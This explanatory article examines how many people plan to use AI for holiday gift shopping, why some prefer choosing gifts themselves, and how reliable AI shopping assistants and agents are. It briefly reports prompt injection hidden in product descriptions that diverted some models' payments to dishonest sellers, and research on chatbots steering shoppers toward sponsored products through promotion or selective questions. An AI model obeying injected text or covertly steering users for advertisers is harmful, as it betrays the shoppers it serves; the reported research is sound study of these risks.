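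These figures make it likely that considerably more than 28% of adults would come across AI while shopping for the holidays, though none of them measures this directly. A direct measurement would require comparing people's answers with a record of what appeared on their screens. The bank's figure is better understood as the share who intended to use AI deliberately.

### Did planned use rise or fall?

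Since wording and population matter so much, the best evidence of a trend comes from polls that the same company repeats. YouGov found a rise, the opposite of the bank's result. 94.5 WPTI reported that the 34% was more than double the previous year's figure, which must have been below 17%. YouGov's 2025 report included more than 700 people who planned to shop in the sales. If each year's sample had 700 people, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.5 points, so chance could not plausibly explain a rise of 17 points or more.

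A low figure for 2025 is also believable because YouGov found that 18% of Black Friday and Cyber Monday shoppers in Britain were likely to use AI to navigate the sales.

Deloitte (2025) found a similar jump a year earlier, with 33% of shoppers planning to use generative AI, up from 15% in 2024. Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2025) put the share at 48%, up nine points, but it surveyed more than 10,000 consumers in ten countries, so its figure isn't for the United States alone.

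Deloitte's survey would be an especially good test of whether planned AI use kept rising in 2026, because it is large and took place at almost the same time as the bank's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Holiday Spending Plans Rise 4% as Retail Goods Outlays Climb* (2026) reports that 4,000 consumers answered between August 26 and September 10, with a margin of error of ±2 points. The article covers spending plans but gives no figure for AI use.

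Optimove reported 49% regular use both in April, for Mother's Day, and in August, for the holidays. The two reports may draw on a single survey, since both had 648 respondents and the holiday survey took place in the spring. If so, the figures would have to match and would not support PPC Land's reading that use held steady.

The strongest reason to doubt that planned AI use fell is that the bank's 2025 result was much higher than those of three other polls. That year, 51% of the bank's respondents planned to use AI, compared with 33% in Deloitte's survey, about 25% in Ipsos's and less than 17% in YouGov's. In 2026, the bank used Ipsos's probability panel and its figure dropped to 28%, close to Ipsos's 2025 result.

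One US poll from 2025 was closer to the bank's. PPC Land reported in a headline that most holiday shoppers would use AI to choose gifts, based on Zeta Global's October survey of 2,000 adults. But Zeta's 83% figure covers only frequent AI users, so it is weak support for a figure that describes all adults.

Differences in the populations surveyed do not easily explain why the 51% is so much higher than YouGov's figure for 2025. Suppose that YouGov's figure referred only to the 46% of adults who were likely to shop in the sales. At most 17% of them planned to use AI, which is about 8% of all adults. For the overall share to reach 51%, the remaining 43 points would have to come from the other 54% of adults, about 80% of whom would have had to plan on using AI. It is hard to see why adults who were not likely to shop in the sales would be nearly five times as likely to plan on using AI as those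 who were.

Planned use therefore probably rose between 2025 and 2026, or at least did not fall by close to 23 points. The evidence for a rise depends heavily on YouGov, which polled shoppers rather than all adults, and another poll repeated in both years could weaken it. The evidence for a fall is weaker, because it depends on a starting figure far higher than Deloitte, Ipsos and YouGov found in 2025.

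## Why people want to choose gifts themselves

In the Bank of America survey, 37% of the people who declined AI said it takes away the personal aspect of gift giving. Colleen Kirk, a professor of marketing and management at New York Institute of Technology (NYIT), explained the complaint to Sataua in terms of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. *Held for Customer* (2018), an NYIT article about Kirk's earlier research, reports that shoppers can feel an item is theirs before they buy it, especially after trying it on or putting it in a cart.

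According to Kirk, people feel ownership of a gift because of the work they put into shopping for it. Someone who browses stores, compares options online and chooses a present feels that they are giving part of themselves with it. When AI searches and chooses for them, the giver still pays for the present and hands it over, but has skipped the work that would have made it feel like theirs. "It's like the AI owns the process rather than me," Kirk said.

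There is some evidence that a gift can carry something of its giver. The British Psychological Society describes research by Lara Aknin and Lauren Human (2015), who found that gifts reflecting the giver's own self bring the two people closer. But this finding concerns what the gift is, and Kirk's argument concerns how the giver found it. A jazz lover could ask a chatbot for a good jazz record, and the present would reflect them just as well. (Aknin and Human also warned that somebody who always gives such presents may look self-obsessed.)

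### Guilt about messages written with AI

Kirk's own evidence comes from five experiments on how people feel after using AI to write heartfelt messages. She ran them with the marketing researchers Julian Givi and Danielle Hass, and they were published in the *Journal of Consumer Behaviour*. Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026) describe the results for general readers in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*. Hundreds of participants imagined using generative AI to write appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters to people they cared about. In every scenario, they felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves.

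People who imagined buying a card with a printed message felt no guilt, but those who imagined a friend secretly writing the message felt as guilty as those who used AI. Guilt was lower when the message never reached anyone and when the recipient was an acquaintance.

Givi and colleagues attribute this pattern to a "source-credit discrepancy," a gap between who wrote the words and who appears to have written them. A printed card misleads nobody because everyone knows the buyer didn't write it. Hass's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, which includes the five experiments, likewise concludes that people feel guilty because they see the act as dishonest. Both accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size, so it's hard to say whether the guilt is strong enough to put people off. The participants also only imagined the situation, and people may feel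 differently about a message they have actually sent.

The result for printed cards is hard to explain by ownership. Someone who buys a card didn't write its message, so if missing effort caused the guilt, buying a card should cause it too. The experiments therefore support an explanation based on honesty more than one based on ownership.

As with a printed card, nobody thinks the giver made the sweater, but the recipient usually assumes that the giver picked it. If the honesty account is right, givers should feel guilty only if AI picked the sweater and they let the recipient believe otherwise. A giver who admits that ChatGPT found it should feel no guilt, but by Kirk's account would still lack a sense of ownership. Kirk believes the concern about messages extends to gifts, which is plausible, but the five experiments didn't test it.

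Earlier work by Kirk and Givi on messages from companies also suggests that honesty matters. Newswise's *Do customers perceive AI-written communications as less authentic?* describes one scenario in which participants imagined a heartfelt note from a salesperson who had helped them buy a set of weights. Innovate Long Island's *Study: Consumers authentically annoyed by AI content* reports that people preferred AI-generated messages labeled as such to ones signed by a company representative. They also objected less when AI had only edited the message, and when the message was factual.

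The experiment in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and Merzdorf, 2026) is more directly relevant to ownership because its 401 participants wrote something. Each wrote a thank-you letter or a private reflection on gratitude, with an AI that either asked reflective questions after they paused or suggested text as they typed. Participants' well-being improved after the exercise. They found the text suggestions easier to use than the questions, but those who accepted more suggestions felt less agency, or control over what they were doing.

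This is roughly what Kirk would predict. However, participants chose how many suggestions to accept, and people who felt uninvolved from the start may have accepted more. The result still gives some reason to think that the amount of work AI takes over affects how the writer feels. That may partly explain why only 7% of adults in the bank's survey wanted AI's help with a card or message.

### When AI recommends the gift

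Research on AI-chosen gifts is newer, and there is less of it. In *Gift giving in the age of AI* (2024), Fu, Dose and Dimitriu found across five studies that givers' use of AI gift tools depends on how close they are to the recipient. They attribute this to two motives. Preference matching is finding something the recipient will like, and relational signaling is using the gift to show how well the giver knows the recipient and how much the relationship matters. An AI tool could be excellent at matching preferences and still seem useless for relational signaling.

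In *Gift Giving with AI Assistant*, Ioku and Watamura (2026) studied both giving and receiving gifts, with 567 participants from a crowdsourcing platform. Givers were more likely to use AI recommendations for a "hi-bye friend," someone they know only well enough to greet, than for a close friend. Recipients were less grateful when they knew that AI, rather than a human, had recommended the gift, whether it came from a close friend or a hi-bye friend.

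But the penalty depends on the recipient finding out. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested this with written messages from a person called Alex. One group was told nothing about how Alex had produced the message or that the study was about AI. A second group was told that Alex had written it without a chatbot, and a third that a chatbot had generated all of it. A fourth group imagined being unsure which was true.

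The University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports that people judged the sender harshly when they knew AI had written the message. Those who were told nothing about AI assumed that a human had written it and formed a good impression. Gift recipients are probably even less suspicious, because a pair of gloves shows no sign of AI use, whereas a message may sound like a chatbot.

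Some recipients may not mind knowing that a giver used AI. In a RetailWire discussion of AI and holiday gifts, the commentator Brad Halverson doubted that many people would care, because the giver knows the recipient best and makes the final decision. Georganne Bender, another commentator, asked, "And how would you ever know?" These are only opinions, and the drop in gratitude that Ioku and Watamura found is evidence against Halverson's view.

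Telling the recipient that AI helped choose a gift may therefore make them somewhat less grateful, but if the findings about messages also apply to gifts, the giver's guilt comes from keeping quiet.

### Do recipients notice the thought?

People who object that AI makes a gift less personal may assume that recipients value the time and thought behind it. Zhang and Epley (2012) tested this assumption in *Exaggerated, Mispredicted, and Misplaced* with visitors to the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago.

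Forty-four visitors first predicted how much a friend would appreciate different presents, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they predicted 7.44 for a carefully chosen gift and 4.45 for one chosen almost at random. They predicted a similar gap between gifts the friend liked (7.51) and disliked (4.38). They therefore expected the giver's effort to matter about as much as whether the friend liked the present.

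In the first experiment, 99 visitors recalled either a gift they had received or one they had given. Among recipients of a disliked gift, appreciation correlated strongly with how much thought they believed had gone into it (0.80). Among recipients of a liked gift, the correlation was −0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero. Givers believed nearly the opposite, that their thought had counted more clearly when the gift was liked (0.47) than when it was not (0.28).

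Zhang and Epley argue that a good present holds the recipient's attention by itself, while a bad present from someone close needs explaining, so the recipient wonders what the giver was thinking. These correlations come from small groups. Among the 25 people who recalled receiving a gift they liked, the correlation was −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.51 to 0.27, so a weak positive relationship remains possible.

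The second experiment, with 161 visitors, changed the order of the questions. When recipients of a liked gift rated their appreciation before the giver's thought, the correlation between the two was 0.01. When they rated the thought first, it was 0.62. Recipients evidently consider the thought relevant, but it often doesn't come to mind.

The next two experiments used real gifts. In the third, 336 visitors took part in pairs, some with a friend or relative they had come with and others with a stranger. The researchers told each giver either to think hard about the choice or not to think about it, and the giver then picked one of five small items, such as a deck of cards or a keychain. To make the items seem better or worse, the researchers first showed both people an example gift, either a dull wooden ruler or an attractive desk toy. In the fourth experiment, they paired 150 visitors with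 strangers, left out the example gift and also asked how close each person felt to the other. In both experiments, the recipient knew which instructions the giver had received.

The table gives the average ratings from 0 to 10.

| Experiment and rating | Chosen with thought | Chosen without thought |
|---|---|---|
| Third: appreciation of a relatively good gift from a friend or relative | 7.07 | 7.47 |
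| Third: appreciation of a relatively bad gift from a friend or relative | 7.38 | 5.74 |
| Fourth: recipient's appreciation of a stranger's gift | 7.22 | 7.39 |
| Fourth: recipient's closeness to the giver | 3.31 | 3.41 |
| Fourth: giver's closeness to the recipient | 3.70 | 2.62 |

The thought behind a gift made a clear difference to recipients only when a friend or relative gave them a relatively bad one. In the fourth experiment, putting thought into a gift for a stranger made givers feel closer to the recipient by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It had no detectable effect on the recipients, although the givers had expected a carefully chosen gift to make them more appreciative and feel closer.

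These results suggest that people who refuse AI to keep gifts personal do gain something, but that much of the benefit goes to them rather than the recipient. Lora Monfared, the Bank of America executive who commented on the survey, seemed to make a similar point when she told *Fortune* that "people want to feel good about what they're giving." However, Zhang and Epley found the effect on closeness among strangers exchanging museum souvenirs. They chose strangers because friends and relatives already feel so close that an increase would be hard to detect. The effect may be smaller when someone spends an evening looking for a present for a sister they are already close to.

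The Chicago results also conflict with the research on AI. In Chicago, recipients appreciated a relatively good gift no less when they learned that the giver had chosen it without thinking. In Ioku and Watamura's study, recipients were less grateful when they learned that AI had recommended the gift. Perhaps AI bothers people in a way that carelessness does not. Or perhaps asking about AI recommendations makes people think about how the giver chose, as asking about thought first did in the second Chicago experiment.

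### Would a better match please more?

If recipients respond mostly to the present itself, an AI shopping assistant that finds a better one could make them happier. Some of the evidence that they value a good match comes from *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011). In five studies, including ones on wedding and birthday presents, recipients were more grateful for gifts they had asked for than for other gifts. Givers expected no difference, and they overestimated how considerate an unrequested gift would seem.

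Barking Up The Wrong Tree's *Are the best gifts surprises or things the recipient specifically asks for?* quotes the results of the last two studies, which looked at exceptions. Givers became more willing to follow a request when the recipient named one specific gift instead of a list. Givers also thought recipients would appreciate a requested present more than money, but recipients preferred the money. Cash requires no thought about the recipient's taste, so this result is particularly strong evidence against the belief that the choosing is what counts.

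The gift studies call for caution because Francesca Gino co-authored them. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes how a group of her co-authors started a review to address concerns about the research they had published with her. Their project, Many Co-Authors, invited all 143 of her co-authors to say where the data for each study came from, and publishes the answers without vetting them. The concerns don't show that anything is wrong with the gift studies, but they make independent support more valuable.

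*Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive*, by Ward and Broniarczyk, describes an experiment that 88 students completed as either gift givers or recipients. The recipients listed presents they wanted in a gift registry, and the researchers matched each giver with either a close friend or a more distant one. Close friends were less likely than distant ones to choose something from the list, and their presents satisfied the recipients less. Knowing someone well seems to have encouraged givers to trust their own judgment over the recipient's stated wishes.

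More recent research finds similar gaps between givers and recipients. In *Gift Givers Over Avoid Sending Used Gifts* (2025), givers worried more than recipients about whether a present was new, and less about whether it matched the recipient's taste. *Asymmetries in Gift-Exchange* found that givers put more weight than recipients on a gift being original and useful, partly because they wanted it to be a surprise. Following a list makes that difficult, while a gift suggested by a chatbot can still be a surprise, although the giver may suspect that the chatbot suggests the same thing to everyone.

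None of this shows that AI chooses better gifts. A requested gift works because the information comes from the recipient, while a chatbot usually has only what the giver tells it. Someone who types one line about their sister's hobbies leaves out most of what they know about her, and the suggestion could easily be worse than their own idea. Asking the sister would give better information than either the chatbot or the giver has.

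However, recipients don't always want to be asked what they would like. Epstein, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University, cites a study in which 51.2% of people wanted their partner to choose a gift using what they already knew about them, while 26.7% wanted their partner to ask. In Epstein's own study, people rated asking as the best way for a partner to show understanding, but rated relying on existing knowledge as better for showing care and effort. So recipients may enjoy a present more if they requested it, but still hope that someone will think of the right one without asking.

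People who use AI mainly because they fear choosing a bad gift may be worrying more than they need to. Mu and Givi (2025) found in *Who cares more?* that choosing a good gift matters more to givers than to recipients, and that givers overestimate the harm a bad gift would do.

### An objection to AI or to any outsourcing?

The Bank of America survey asked why people would not use AI, so the 37% can include people who would be just as unwilling to use a personal shopper. Research has to compare AI with other kinds of help to separate objections to AI from objections to help in general.

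Much of givers' reluctance seems to predate AI. In Ward and Broniarczyk's research, close friends who ignored gift registries were turning down help from the recipient, the best possible source. They strayed from the list only when the recipient would know who had given the present, which suggests that they wanted to get credit for knowing their friend, not to find something the friend would like more. They also persuaded themselves that their own choice matched the friend's taste better than the items on the list.

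In an earlier test, 117 people rated "choose something that the recipient would like" as their most important goal, at 6.24 out of 7. Expressing the relationship came second, at 5.38. When the two goals conflicted, close friends often chose gifts that expressed the relationship while believing they were choosing what the recipient would like. A shopper who says that AI would make a present less personal could be reasoning in a similar way.

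The guilt experiments also suggest that the objection isn't specific to AI, because people felt as guilty about secretly using a human ghostwriter as they did about using AI. A personal shopper who secretly picks a present is in a similar position to the ghostwriter, and would take over as much of the searching that creates psychological ownership as a chatbot would. Both the guilt and ownership explanations therefore imply that hiring a personal shopper should trouble a giver about as much as using a chatbot.

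Fu and colleagues found that revealing the giver's identity made people more willing to use an AI tool for a close friend, because it lowered the expectation that the gift itself had to signal the relationship. With registries, however, getting credit made close friends less willing to accept help. Both findings concern relational signaling, but the effects are opposite, and it's not obvious why.

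Recipients seem to object to AI in particular. Ioku and Watamura compared gifts recommended by AI with gifts recommended by a person, and recipients were less grateful for the AI-recommended gifts even though both givers had outside help. This is the most direct evidence of such an objection, but it is only one study. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins describes six studies by psychologists at the University of Kent, with nearly 4,000 UK participants. Participants judged people who handed tasks to AI more harshly than people who did the work themselves, most of all for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. But that comparison is between using AI and having no help, so someone who hired a speechwriter might have been judged just as harshly.

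The givers in Ioku and Watamura's study did not clearly object to AI in particular either. When choosing for a close friend, they were no less likely to use human recommendations than AI ones. If they had objected only to help from a machine, they should have clearly preferred human advice, but the published summary reports no such preference.

### A present for a sister

Suppose that a man wants to buy a present for his sister, who cycles to work. He could choose it in three ways:

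- **Alone.** He remembers that she complained about cold hands, spends an evening comparing gloves and buys a pair.
- **By AI from a prompt.** He asks a chatbot for a present under $60 for a sister who likes cycling, and buys the first suggestion, which happens to be the same gloves.
- **From his own ideas, narrowed by AI.** He thinks of gloves, a travel mug and a bicycle repair class, asks the chatbot to compare them and settles on the gloves.

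The present is identical, so any difference has to come from how he chose it. The table extends the research to this case, including the findings on messages and on gifts between strangers.

| Research and outcome | Alone | By AI from a prompt | Own ideas, narrowed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk: his sense of ownership | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Givi and colleagues: his guilt if he says nothing | None | Some | Little or none |
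| Zhang and Epley: how close he feels to her | Closer | Less close | Probably closer |
| Zhang and Epley: her appreciation if she likes the gloves | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Zhang and Epley: her appreciation if she dislikes them and knows how he chose | Higher | Lower | Probably higher |
| Ioku and Watamura: her gratitude if she knows about the AI | Does not apply | Lower than after human advice | Possibly somewhat lower |

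Gino and Flynn's results predict that his sister would be most grateful if she had asked for the gloves, whichever of the three methods he used to buy them. Ward and Broniarczyk's research predicts that if the two are close, he might well have ignored a list from her.

The methods could also lead to different presents, in which case a better match would have to make up for the lack of thought. The third Chicago experiment allows a rough estimate. A gift that a friend or relative chose carefully scored about 7.2 on average, whether it was relatively good or bad. A gift chosen without thought scored 7.47 if it was good and 5.74 if it was bad. If *q* is the chance that the thoughtless gift is a good one, its expected score is 5.74 + 1.73*q*. This equals 7.2 when *q* is about 0.84, so the thoughtless method would have to produce a good gift roughly five times in six to match the careful one.

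That estimate probably makes using the chatbot look worse than it is. The experiment's thoughtless givers could pick at random, whereas the brother has at least mentioned cycling, and the "good" and "bad" gifts were the same five souvenirs. The estimate also assumes that his sister knows how he chose. If she doesn't, she may credit him with thought he never put in, and even a poor present would do him little harm. In this example, careful choosing matters mainly when the present is a disappointment.

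Kirk recommends the third method. She told Sataua that gift shoppers should come up with their own ideas first and then use AI to narrow the options. The brother would use what he knows about his sister to think of gifts, and the chatbot would compare prices and materials. Givi and colleagues are a little less strict about messages. They would let AI suggest ideas or help with writer's block, provided that the writer edits the result and adds details only they would know.

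Research gives this advice some indirect support. Bui and colleagues found that writers who accepted more AI text had weaker agency. Fu and colleagues found that people used gift tools more when the tools took turns with them in a conversation, especially when the gifts were for close friends. A direct test would have some givers start with their own ideas and others with a chatbot's, then compare how givers and recipients felt about the gifts.

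Kirk is more relaxed about using AI for less personal shopping. She thinks it fits well with finding coupons, comparing prices and buying groceries or household supplies, where it saves time and money without taking control of a meaningful purchase. AI can also help with buying gifts. Once the brother has decided on the gloves, for example, he can ask a chatbot to find a coupon for them without giving up any of the choosing.

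## Distrust of AI recommendations and purchases

In the Bank of America survey, 26% of the people who declined to use AI said they did not trust its recommendations. The survey did not include a question about what they thought would go wrong. Given a request such as "a gift under $50 for a father who cooks," an AI shopping assistant reads the request, retrieves products, ranks them, writes an answer, and checks price and stock. A shopping agent then places the order. Researchers have measured errors at most of these steps.

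### Reading the request

The request has one firm condition, the price, and AI models handle such conditions well. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that the newest models tested almost never broke an instruction to stick to a given budget, color or brand.

The rest of the request is vague. The shopper hasn't said what the father cooks, what he already owns or how soon the present has to arrive. An assistant can ask, offer different suggestions for different answers, or guess.

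Visa tested 22 AI agents on buying a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Roberts (2026) explains in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the shopper was also an AI agent, which had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. The agent being tested had to ask the right questions to discover the rest. For example, the shopper might need a TV that works with a child's game console and comes with a 30-day return window.

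The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. In the other 43% or so of cases, they bought the wrong product or failed to suggest a suitable one. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that many agents misunderstood preferences or didn't know what to ask.

A Google Gemini agent and a Meta agent tied for first at 82%. An Anthropic Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The five most expensive models averaged 67%, and the five cheapest averaged 50%.

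The ranking is less precise than it looks. Each agent made 15 different shopping trips, but no score out of 15 rounds to 82%, 76% or 64%. Those percentages match 37, 34 and 29 out of 45, so Visa may have run each trip three times. The margin of error on the top score would be about 11 points if the 45 runs were independent, but repeats of the same trip are not really independent.

*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, measured only the quality of advice. It gave ten models 169 requests based on real shopping needs, including gifts, and experts wrote a checklist for each request. "Core" checks cover what any acceptable reply must do, such as respecting the shopper's conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 95.9% of these checks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 89.0%.

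Those figures are the shares of individual checks passed, and a reply has to pass several checks at once. If a request had five Core checks and failures were independent, GPT-6.1 Sol would pass all five 81% of the time (0.959⁵) and Claude Opus 5 would do so 56% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder requests, which would make the true rates of passing all five higher.

"Excellence" checks measure help beyond the minimum, such as useful comparisons and advice that depends on what the shopper still has to find out. Claude Opus 5 did best but passed only 39.8% of these checks, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 29.6%. For the father's present, a model might name three acceptable kitchen tools but do little to help the shopper choose between them.

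Guessing was a fairly small problem in this test. When the purchase should have depended on an unknown fact, 5.3% of replies treated at least one unknown as settled. That looks much better than Visa's result, but Dai and colleagues had told the models to leave unknowns open, and they didn't test whether a model could get the missing facts from a shopper.

### Finding products

A language model's training stops at some date, so an assistant that relied only on its training data could recommend a pan that is no longer sold or never existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy of fetching product details, prices and availability from outside sources, and calls keeping this information current a major engineering difficulty.

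Newer tests compare AI answers with real products. *RealWorldShop* (2026) checks whether a recommendation matches the price, features and delivery terms listed in a catalog of 3.28 million products from a large shopping site. *ShoppingComp* (2025) tests whether models can find real products that meet complicated needs despite irrelevant search results, and whether they recognize safety risks.

An assistant may also miss good products because a shop blocks it, so the present it recommends as the best may only be the best from the shops that let it in. According to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), Amazon blocks outside shopping agents such as Meta's Muse, while Walmart admits approved agents within limits set by the customer.

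Searching more widely doesn't always help. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and contractors. They scored each purchase by the customer's benefit:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the value to the customer of having the need met, and *P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, in which case the customer loses *P*.

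When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant results cluttered the agents' working memory and led to poor early offers, which the agents accepted. These were 2025 models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

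### What moves a product up the ranking

Allouah and colleagues studied how AI models choose a product once a search has found several suitable ones. On a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four, they randomly changed the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and recorded which product each model bought. Because the changes were random, differences in the models' choices show the effect of each change.

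They summarized the results with a standard model of choice, in which each feature of a product raises or lowers its appeal by an amount β. If a product's chance of selection is *p*, adding the feature changes it to:

*p* × e^β / (1 − *p* + *p* × e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop had a β of 1.06, which raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3%. The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. Its first row applies the formula to the published β values and ignores the product that has to move down.

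| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Unlike ratings, a product's position on the page is not a sensible reason to prefer it. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. A shop could move a $24 pepper mill to the top row, charge about $48 and expect these models to buy it as often as before. The price would still be under the $50 limit, so the shopper might never notice.

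Telling the models to ignore products' positions made little difference. Among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the one rated 0.1 stars higher 28.7% of the time.

How much a product's position in a list affects an AI agent's choice depends heavily on the model and the test. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that agents overwhelmingly chose the first product when prices were equal. But for price-sensitive models, first place was worth no more than 3.2% of the price, or about $1.30 on a $40 gift. For two small models whose choices price had little effect on, it was worth more than 80%.

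Bansal and colleagues found that leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results. The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect, with agents accepting the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Taking the first of several equal offers doesn't hurt the shopper, but an agent that doesn't wait will also miss a better offer that arrives later.

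AI models can choose different products even if they come from the same company. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products a total of 1,980 times, and each model chose a different product most often. These differences make it hard to treat any one model's first choice as the best gift, though they don't prove error, since several presents could suit the father equally well.

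### What sellers write

Sellers can influence what AI shoppers choose by changing their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

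In the simulated market, some dishonest businesses claimed fake awards, made up reviews or made alarming claims about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI in a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

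### Writing the answer and checking the price

An assistant can choose a reasonable product and still describe it wrongly. Dai and colleagues sorted the Core failures by type and found that the most common, at 30.8% of failures, was a claim that the product records didn't support. For example, an assistant might write that a pan works on an induction stove when the shop's page has no information about induction.

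Another 22.1% were unjustified promises that a product would suit the shopper. A pan may be stainless steel, for example, but that doesn't mean it is ideal for a particular father. Both kinds of error occurred in every model tested.

When a purchase should have depended on an unknown fact, 19.4% of replies made an unsupported product claim. That average counts weaker and leading models equally, so it probably overstates the problem for someone using a leading assistant.

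Evidence that belonged to a different product accounted for 10.0% of Core failures, and unsupported facts about the transaction accounted for 5.5%. Among replies that met the shopper's needs and got the product facts right, 13.0% still failed a check on whether the plan made sense as a whole.

The models in this test worked from saved records, so the results don't cover prices that change after a search. In a YouGov survey, 56% of respondents worried about outdated information. A $48 knife can exceed a $50 limit if a sale ends and the price rises to $55, or if shipping adds more than $2. An assistant therefore has to check the total again just before the purchase.

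### Who pays for the recommendation

People may also distrust an assistant because they suspect it is designed to benefit a shop rather than them. A shop can pay the assistant's operator for advertisements or a fee on each sale, or it can run the assistant itself and keep the profit.

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it charged shops a small fee on completed purchases. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. Shoppers can't easily check this, because they see only one ranking and have nothing to compare it with.

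Shops that run their own assistants have a simpler incentive, because they benefit when an order grows, which may not suit a shopper with a $50 limit. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of its business. Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. This doesn't show that Sparky persuaded anyone to spend more, since people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help.

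In tests of AI agents, a "Sponsored" tag made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. However, advertisers usually pay for a better position as well. When a sponsored product moves from the bottom row to the top, the two effects combined raise its chance of being chosen from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A chatbot can also persuade the shopper directly. In experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book using a chatbot or an ordinary search page, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes the results from 2,012 participants. Substantially more people chose the sponsored books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement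 in search results.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead, and the groups did not differ significantly in this choice. So the chatbot changed what people chose, but there is no clear evidence that they valued the book less. A poor present for a father might be a more serious disappointment than a poor choice of a cheap e-book for oneself.

*Selective Elicitation* examines a less visible form of influence, in which an assistant steers shoppers through the questions it asks. An assistant that earns more from electrical appliances could ask a shopper whether their father likes gadgets but never whether his knives are blunt. Its ranking could then follow the shopper's answers and still favor the advertiser. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows how this could work but not how often it happens.

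### Handing over the payment

To order a gift, an AI agent needs a delivery address and a way to pay. It may also know the shopper's budget and a lot about the recipient. In Visa's research on trust in AI shopping, about 85% of US respondents said it was important to see what data a company collects and to be able to customize or delete their shopping information.

An AI agent can pay with a token instead of the card number, as in ChatGPT Wallet. According to SonicLinker's *How Visa Enables AI Agents to Shop and Pay*, Visa's token works only for limited purposes. The agent applies the shopper's rules, the shopper approves the purchase with a passkey (a digital key stored on their device), and Visa confirms the payment.

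Spending limits add a second barrier. Digital Applied's *Visa + OpenAI* (2026) reports that under an arrangement announced in June 2026, the system enforces the shopper's limit before it authorizes a payment in ChatGPT. With a $50 limit, the agent couldn't buy the father a $300 mixer.

Tokens and limits protect the shopper from theft and overspending, but an agent can still order a useless $40 garlic press. The approval step is meant to prevent that, and the formula from the simulated market gives a rough idea of its value. Bansal and colleagues set the value of a suitable purchase at about twice its price, so a suitable $40 present is worth $80, a net benefit of $40, while an unsuitable one loses $40.

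Suppose the agent finds a suitable present 57% of the time, as in Visa's test, and otherwise buys a useless one that the shopper can't return. The average benefit is 0.57 × $80 − $40 = $5.60. If the shopper reviews every purchase and rejects all the bad ones, the average rises to 0.57 × $40 = $22.80. Even for an agent as good as the two leaders in Visa's test, a review would raise the average benefit from $25.60 to $32.80.

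Real shoppers won't catch every mistake, and reviewing takes time. Many shops accept returns, which makes unreviewed purchases less risky than in this example. Approval works best for catching errors the shopper can see, such as the wrong color or a high total. If the agent mistakes a pan for one that works on induction stoves, the approval screen may show nothing wrong.

### Who bears the loss from a mistaken order?

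Roberts reports that it is unclear who is liable when an AI agent makes a rogue purchase or commits fraud. In June 2026, Kahn reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that experts believed the industry still lacked standards for security, fraud prevention and returns.

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, which should help if a thief takes control of a shopper's AI agent. But a charge is unauthorized only if whoever made it had no authority to use the card, and the shopper deliberately gave the agent that authority. If the agent buys something the shopper didn't want, the bank could reasonably argue that the purchase wasn't fraudulent.

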